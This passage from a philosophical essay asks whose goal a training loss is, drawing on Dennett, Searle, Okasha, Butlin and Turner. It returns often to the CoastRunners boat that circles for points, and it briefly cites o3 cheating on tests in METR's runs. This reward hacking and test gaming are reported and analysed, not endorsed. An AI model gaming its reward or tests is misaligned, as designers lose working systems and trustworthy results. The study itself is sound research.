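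Popa also argues that explanations of AI behaviour need to include these human goals. A learning system's internal operations are often too opaque to show why it did something, but people can understand what its designers were trying to achieve if the designers are open about it. An explanation that leaves out human goals also seems to leave no one responsible.

Popa applies the view to three failures. A Mars rover that has learned its own ways of exploring falls into a hole, so it can't meet its goal of exploring further. A toy robot learns to run around a flat, which entertains a child as its designers intended, but it injures the child and so breaks another norm, safety. A mental-health app classifies a user as recovered too early and stops recommending action, so it fails at its task of monitoring. In each case, Popa identifies what went wrong by comparing the behaviour with human goals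 and values.

None of these is a clear case of a gamed reward. The rover, for example, gains nothing by being in the hole. The CoastRunners boat is a harder case for Popa. By comparing its behavior with human goals, we can still correctly conclude that the agent failed to race and its designers should fix the problem. But the comparison doesn't explain why the boat kept returning to the same three targets just as they reappeared. The written reward explains that very well.

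Circling also wasn't one of the sub-goals that Popa allows AI systems to set, because those serve the designers' goals and circling defeated the goal of racing. And it seems wrong to say that the goal of repeatedly hitting those targets belonged to people, when nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

Popa could keep most of the view by no longer inferring "people have this goal" from "people set this goal". The boat got its reward from people and had no rival goal of survival or reproduction. The revised view would be that AI systems have only derived goals, some of which nobody wants. Designers would still be responsible, because people are responsible for careless drafting as well as for what they meant.

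Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to reach a view close to Popa's. A bed is for sleeping on because its makers and users give it that purpose, not because of anything in the wood. Fourie treats the purposes of AI systems in the same way, as something that people impose through design, training and deployment. On this view, unintended behaviour can arise by accident, when training, user inputs and other causes combine to produce a result that nobody aimed at.

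This fits a one-off mishap better than it fits the boat, because training reinforces circling whenever it earns the agent more points. But Fourie also says that people can impose different goals at different levels of a complex artefact, and that these may conflict. OpenAI's team set points as the goal of the training run and racing as the goal of the project, but wanted only racing.

### Dennett's coin detector

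Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) starts with the part of a drinks machine that checks coins. American engineers build it to accept quarters. A quarter puts it into a state, Q, that allows a sale. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into state Q. People call this a mistake because the device is for detecting quarters.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin also triggers state Q. If a Panamanian company chose the device for that reason, state Q now indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter, which used to be the right coin, causes a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett thinks the device's function depends on what people have chosen it for, and that there is no deeper fact inside it about what state Q really means.

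When OpenAI adopted the CoastRunners score, the rule for awarding points likewise stayed the same, but what counted as a mistake changed. Circling in the lagoon might be a clever trick to a player seeking a high score, but it is a failure to a team measuring racing ability. As Krakovna and colleagues noted, researchers who only want to know whether their algorithm can find loopholes may be pleased with it. A formula can therefore have different purposes, each derived from the people using it, and inspecting the code won't reveal which one it has.

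### A robot bodyguard

Later in the essay, Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way is to hibernate in a capsule for about 400 years. You can't trust anyone to look after it for that long, so you build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee everything that might happen in four centuries, so the robot has to be able to set its own goals along the way. It will meet other robots, some of which may compete with it or try to trick it.

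Dennett points out that your precautions may fail. The robot may spend a century on a foolish project, or another robot may convince it to give up its mission for some other cause, which could be fatal to you. Yet on the view that artefacts have only derived goals, everything the robot aims at still derives from its job of protecting you. This view therefore implies that a derived goal can directly oppose the interests of the person it derives from.

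The robot's turning against you doesn't show that it has acquired goals of its own. Four centuries of learning might have given it such goals, but a robot with two wires crossed might carry your capsule into a river on its first day, and nobody would call it independent for that. A mismatch with the maker's interests may come from new goals or from bad workmanship, so the mismatch alone doesn't establish which.

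Dennett uses the robot mainly to make a point about people. He borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea that organisms are survival machines for their genes. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because you built it to preserve you, then human purposes are derived too, because natural selection shaped people to preserve their genes. People can also act against the "interests" of their genes, as a monk does by taking a vow of celibacy.

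The conclusion concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way thoughts and words are about things. In a passage that Nanay quotes, Dennett compares a remembered shopping list with a written one, and holds that neither means anything apart from the larger purposes it serves. He thinks human purposes are real even though they are derived, so a machine's purposes could be too. The chain of derivation ends with natural selection, which gives organisms purposes without having a mind.

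### The defence of original purposes

John Searle, Dennett's best-known opponent on this question, holds that human thoughts are about things because of what brains do, while words, maps and computer programs are about things only because people with such thoughts use or interpret them. On this view, natural selection explains how brains came to exist but has no purposes to pass on. When people say what evolution "designed" an organ to do, they are describing the organ from their own point of view.

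The disagreement continues in work on AI. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies a distinction based on Searle's to language models, but allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction for both brains and machines. It identifies intentionality with a finite structure that generates correct outputs across a whole domain, whether in silicon or in living tissue.

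Nanay objects to Dennett on biological grounds. First, selection may only remove organisms, in which case mutation and inheritance explain why the survivors have their traits. Second, to say that a human mind has a function in the way a corkscrew does, Dennett needs to show that it belongs to the same type as the ancestral minds that selection acted on. A corkscrew has its function because someone designed corkscrews of that type to open bottles.

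According to Nanay, every way of defining the type fails. Defining it by function is circular, because function is what Dennett is trying to explain. Defining it by shape leaves out malformed hearts, which are still hearts. Defining it by descent puts an eagle's wing in the same type as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. Counting only recent ancestors would make the definition circular again, because how recent they must be depends on when selection began to favour a different function. Nanay concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense that people do not, but adds that this doesn't show that computers can't think.

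A biologist might reply that classifying hearts is a practical matter and that Nanay asks for too strict a definition. That dispute hardly matters for the written loss, because Searle and Dennett agree that a formula typed by engineers gets its content from people. They disagree about whether people's own purposes have a different kind of source. On both views, OpenAI's reward could come entirely from people and still favour something that none of them wanted.

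The philosopher Fred Dretske defended original intentionality in another way. He thought that even a compass has a little of it, according to *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. The needle is about magnetic north, in a weak sense, because magnetic north causes it to point that way. On this view, aboutness is common in nature and doesn't need a maker. But if someone puts a magnet beside the compass, the needle swings towards the magnet, exactly as physics requires, and this is a mistake only if the compass is for finding north. Similarly, the CoastRunners program counted the boat's targets correctly, and the result was wrong only because people had wanted a race.

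## Does the loss belong to the training process, to the trained model, or to no one?

Nobody at OpenAI wanted a boat that drove in circles, although people created the score that led it to do so. If earning points was a goal, it most likely belonged to the training process, which adjusted the agent until it scored well, or to the trained agent, which kept scoring. One could have the goal without the other, since engineers can delete the training program and keep the agent. The score may instead have caused the boat's behavior without being anyone's goal.

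### A process that goes downhill

The case for assigning the loss to the training process is that the written loss predicts what training does, while the designers' wishes often don't. In the four-point example, the designer wants few errors, but gradient descent on the hinge loss moves w from 0.1 to −0.1 and adds two errors. Training doesn't always get far in minimizing the loss, as the weighted pneumonia networks showed, but people also have goals they fail to reach.

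Moving steadily downhill on some function doesn't show that a process has a goal, because many processes without goals do this. If a cup of coffee at temperature T stands in a room at 20 degrees, the quantity (T − 20)² falls until it reaches zero. This happens from any starting temperature, and happens again if someone reheats the cup, but nobody thinks the coffee is trying to reach 20 degrees. Such a function is also easy to invent for any process that never returns to an earlier state, such as the rusting of a gate. If we number its states in the order they occur, minus that number falls at every step.

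*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews how biologists and philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to define goal-directed processes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel defined them by behaviour. A goal-directed system can reach its endpoint from many starting points and by different routes, and it gets back on course when disturbed, as the body does in keeping the water content of blood at 90%. But a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up at the bottom, and rolls back there if pushed. Nagel added a condition to exclude results of simple physical law, but Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. Okasha judges that no definition of this kind has managed to exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process, and also allow for goals that are out of reach, such as a salmon's goal of returning to a home stream that has dried up.

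With a convex loss and small steps, gradient descent behaves much like the marble. A defender could answer that the marble just falls, whereas the training program contains a formula and calculates which way is down. That answer works only if the formula is closely enough connected to the course of training.

### Many losses, one course of training

If an engineer multiplies the spam filter's loss by ten and divides the step size by ten, gradient descent takes exactly the same steps. Adding 5 to the loss makes no difference either, because a constant has no slope. These changes barely weaken the view, since all the formulas rank the possible parameter settings in the same order. A defender can say that the goal is the ranking and that the numbers only represent it.

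The policy-gradient loss, whose value hardly matters anyway, is a harder case. Engineers often subtract a constant b, called a baseline, from each return R before they compute this loss:

−(1/n)·Σ (R − b)·log π(a|s)

On average over fresh data, the baseline has no effect on the gradient. The extra term is b times the average of ∇log π(a|s), and that average is

Σ_a π(a|s)·∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

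because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1.

In the earlier example, an agent takes a one-minute route with probability p and a two-minute route otherwise. With a baseline of −1.5, the adjusted returns are +0.5 and −0.5. The average losses on fresh data are as follows.

| Chance of the faster route | Loss without a baseline | Loss with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.04 | 0.00 |
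| 0.9 | −0.56 | −0.07 |

The average gradient is −1 in every cell, so both programs push the agent towards the faster route equally strongly on average. But as the agent improves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, the loss without a baseline goes up and the loss with one goes down. The updates can also differ on a single batch. If the agent happens to take the faster route every time, the formula without a baseline lowers p, while the formula with one raises it.

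It would be more sensible to say that these two programs share the goal of a higher expected return, even though reading the goal off the coded formula would give them different goals. But the expected return is not the formula in the code, and neither program calculates it, because they only have samples.

### Does the code pick out one function?

The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a process is goal-directed when a program that encodes the goal guides it. Okasha considers this a metaphor at best when applied to organisms, because genes react to their surroundings and are not a fixed store of instructions. Training does run on a program, so Mayr's theory may fit training better than it fits anything in biology.

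One problem with this idea is that the training program contains more than the loss. With AdamW, it also shrinks the weights at every step, in a way that no ordinary weight penalty added to the loss reproduces. Other code sets the step size and determines when training stops. The engineers are the ones who regard the loss as the objective and the rest as machinery.

The program can also omit the loss formula, which was supposed to be the goal. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), the derivative of the spam filter's loss with respect to the score f is p − 1 for a spam email and p for a legitimate one. An engineer could code those two expressions directly and never compute −log p. Apart from rounding, the resulting filter would be the same.

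Okasha suggests that part of Mayr's idea may survive if what matters is an inner state that represents the goal. The system could, for example, compare that inner state with its actual state and then change the actual one. Supervised training, where each example comes with the right answer, does something similar. For each email, the program holds the correct label, compares the filter's output with it, and changes the parameters to bring the two closer. If this is enough for a goal, the goal is to match the labels, and the logarithm only determines how strongly the program corrects each mistake. A policy-gradient program has no right answers to compare with, so by this test it may not have a goal.

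The more modest claim that people gave the training process a function avoids most of these problems. Butlin points out that forms of learning themselves have functions, which come from natural selection or from the people who designed them. The function of gradient descent is to lower the losses that engineers supply, much as the function of a pump is to move water. Coffee has no such function, because nobody designed it to cool.

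### What feedback over episodes adds

The trained model could have a goal even if the training process has none. According to Butlin, whether it does depends on the kind of feedback it learned from.

AlexNet, a network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, it classified a picture, and its parameters were then adjusted according to the correct label. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next, so it could never learn to give one answer now for the sake of a better result later. DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games, made moves that changed what appeared on the screen, and its only feedback on them was the change in the score. A move that earns no points may be the only way to reach a part of the game that offers many.

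DQN learns the value of such moves by passing credit backwards. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each move it shifts that estimate in the direction of

R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. Suppose a boat can turn, which earns nothing, and then hit a target worth 10 points. Once the program has learned that hitting the target is worth 10, and with γ = 0.9, the error for turning is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for turning rises, and the boat comes to prefer turning to hitting a nearer target worth 2 points, even though the nearer target pays at once.

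On Butlin's account, a system is an agent with goals if some of its outputs result from learning that uses information about how outputs lead to later inputs and that promotes a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes. AlexNet's parts have functions, because training preserved the weights that had the right effects. But AlexNet has no goals, since a goal belongs to a whole system that acts through an episode.

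A system can therefore receive rewards without having a goal. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best receives rewards, but it generally has no goal because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A language model trained only to predict the next word has no goal either, because its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees afterwards. Reinforcement learning on whole answers could give the model a goal.

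Butlin also accepts that a system can behave exactly like one with a goal and yet have no goal itself, which some people will find hard to believe. Suppose engineers used supervised learning to train a second boat to copy every move that the CoastRunners agent makes. The two boats could be impossible to tell apart in the lagoon, yet only the original would have a goal, because only its training was sensitive to the later effects of its moves. This distinction is meant to settle which standards of success apply to a system, though it is useless for predicting what a boat will do next. Butlin thinks those standards depend on the system's history, so the original boat keeps its goal after engineers stop training it.

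### When the feedback is a proxy

On Butlin's account, an agent's goals depend on the feedback that its learning promotes. An agent trained on a proxy reward therefore has a proxy goal, and the boat in the lagoon achieves that goal.

Okasha discusses a biological case with the same structure, in which some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha doubts the biology and thinks the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but agrees that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function when the two are correlated. Lamps can separate light from oxygen for the plankton, as the lagoon separated points from racing for the boat.

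Sorg and colleagues built a simulated bird whose reward included a recency bonus. On Butlin's account, this bird mostly sought novelty, yet it ate far more worms than the bird that sought only worms. So a designer can benefit from deliberately giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's own.

The account is much less useful for the surrogate losses of ordinary classifiers. If the spam filter has no goals, then low cross-entropy isn't its goal, and we have to explain the gap between cross-entropy and the error count by what its designers were doing.

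### Does a model that games its reward want reward?

Butlin's account doesn't imply the stronger claim that the boat circled because it wanted reward. Butlin says the account does not describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act from a goal rather than from habit.

Okasha describes a test of that last distinction by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and then experimenters make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. A similar test for the boat would be to stop training it and disconnect the score. If its network only turns pictures of the game into steering commands, it will keep circling, because nothing in the pictures has changed. A different kind of agent keeps a table of the rewards it expects in each situation and plans several moves ahead. Once that agent had recorded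 that the targets no longer gave rewards, it could go elsewhere. Either kind of agent might have found the lagoon in training and stayed there, so the circling alone doesn't show which kind the boat is.

Even an agent that plans might not be planning for reward. Throughout training, hitting targets, seeing them fall over and receiving points happened together. A boat could have learned to pursue any of these, and one would happen without the others only if someone changed the game. Complicated behaviour can also have a simple cause. According to Okasha, experiments have shown that Portia spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view. Yet they take long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and seem to plan the route in advance.

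The question is more pressing for language models, because ignorance can't explain why o3 cheated. But o3 had no training reward to gain in METR's runs. It may have wanted high scores, or it may have learned a habit of making tests pass by any available means. Experiments that separate these explanations would give better evidence, for instance by making a model choose between a higher reward and good test results.

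### Turner's four senses of "loss"

Perhaps the mistake is to look for an owner in the first place. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people use "loss function" for four things and confuse them:

- the calculations that a computer carries out during training, which change the model's parameters;
- the mathematical formula that people prove theorems about;
- a formula that supposedly represents a goal or is "aligned with" it;
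- something that a model itself might care about, as when people say that a model wants to minimise its loss.

Turner would keep the calculations and the formula but stop describing losses as representing goals. Turner also thinks the claim that a model cares about loss needs more detail. The model might care about a low number in a particular place in the computer's memory, or about making predictions that match the facts, and these could lead to very different behaviour.

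The objection to saying that a loss "represents" a goal is that "represents" has no clear meaning here. Suppose someone claims that a loss is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. This might mean that a model can get a low loss only by writing a good novel. It might mean that, in some idealised version of the problem, text like that found in good novels gets the lowest loss. Or it might mean that training on this loss, with a particular setup, produces a model that readily writes good novels.

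In Sorg's bird example, which reward "represents" the designer's goal depends on what the word means. The reward for worms alone fits the first meaning, because the bird could earn it only by eating. The reward with the recency bonus fits the third, because it was the one that produced a well-fed bird.

In a follow-up essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues that a loss doesn't have to reflect what designers want, because its role is to "chisel circuits" into a network. Suppose CoastRunners had a target worth a million points in a bay that the boat never entered during training. Hitting it would greatly raise the score, but there is little reason to expect the trained boat to head for the bay, because only the losses calculated during training could change its parameters, and none of them involved that target.

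This is a strong argument against inferring a model's goal from the formula, but it doesn't rule out a model coming to care about its loss. Turner allows that one might, and argues only that this caring would be separate from the calculations that trained the model.

### The replies to Turner

A commenter speaking for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, replied that it is often useful to ask whether a badly behaved model would get a high loss. If it would, training should eventually correct the behaviour, and the only remaining worries are failures of optimisation and disasters that happen before then. If bad behaviour gets a low loss, more training won't help. This seems right, and it is how people came to understand the lagoon example. But one can ask the question without claiming anything about what the loss represents, so Turner could accept it. The commenter thought it plausible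 that training would find a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss, and also plausible that it would find one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals.

Another commenter defended the idea that a reward can fit or fail to fit its designer's intention. An agent may be rewarded for doing the wrong thing, or it may do the right thing for the wrong reasons. If the first rarely happens, the commenter thought, the reward represents the designer's intention about as well as any reward for outward behaviour can, and replacing it with one that sometimes rewards the wrong thing would seem only to make matters worse. Sorg's bird is a counterexample to that last point, at least if the aim is to get the behaviour, but the rest of the defence holds. Rewarding a boat for going in circles was a mistake about racing, and engineers need some way of saying so. Someone in the same discussion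 answered that they could simply list the situations in which bad behaviour earns the reward.

In a separate discussion, someone gave an example of a reward that captures what a person wants. In noughts and crosses, X receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the person wants X to win in as few turns as possible. The reward captures this goal if we discount later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a win on the third move is worth 0.81 at the start and a win on the fifth about 0.66. Without a discount, both are worth 1, so the reward doesn't favour the quicker win. A reward can therefore fit a goal, but only together with a rule for adding up the rewards. This means that Turner's demand for a clear meaning can be met, for instance by Bowling and colleagues' definition, although a reward that fits a goal in this sense may still be a poor one to train on.

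### Can anyone measure a goal?

Some researchers hope to settle such questions by measuring how goal-directed a system is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard's targets include a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system is directed towards a result to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is optimising for that result. For example, if a mouse in a maze keeps moving towards the cheese, we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is trying to reach the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard first raise some technical problems. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, every path is equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They accept that researchers could fix most of these problems.

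They consider it much harder to say how specific a goal is. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in ordinary trials all three goals predict the same movements. Likewise, the boat's goal might be those three targets, targets in general, or points. Other agents complicate matters further. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

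Inspecting a trained network may not reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained further classifiers, both linear and non-linear, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because networks can realise the same goal in many ways.

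The experiment is weaker than the argument, because a failure to read something from raw weights may be due to the method, as they acknowledge, and because the networks were classifiers, which on Butlin's account had functions but no goals to find. The point about specificity is more persuasive. Okasha, arguing from biology, similarly concludes that behaviour leaves the goal of a process heavily underdetermined. But further trials can still rule out some candidate goals. Replacing the cheese with bread, or moving the boat's targets elsewhere on the course, will reveal something about what the animal or the agent was after.

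The argument also does not show that the loss is nobody's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves write that "Absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence". If every attribution of a goal depends on the framework people bring to a system, so does the claim that a system has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

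### How the answers compare

| Whose goal is the loss? | What this explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The training process's | Why training moves parameters in directions that designers don't want | Why cooling coffee has no goal, and which of several interchangeable formulas is the goal |
| The trained model's | Why an agent gives up a small reward now for a larger one later, and why the boat keeps circling after training ends | Surrogate losses in classifiers, which have no goals on Butlin's account, and whether the boat is after targets, points or reward |
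| No one's | Why rewards that never came up in training need not matter to the model | Why some trained systems seem to plan, and what makes a reward a mistake |

The slope of the loss is enough to predict the course of training, and adding that the process "wants" to go down doesn't improve the prediction. Describing a trained model by a goal, however, can help predict its behaviour. If someone moved the three targets out of the lagoon and the boat followed them, it would be useful to say that the boat was after targets. If it kept circling in empty water, that description would be wrong, and a record of what training had reinforced would explain its behaviour better. The engineers could not have told from the scoring formula alone which of these boats they had.
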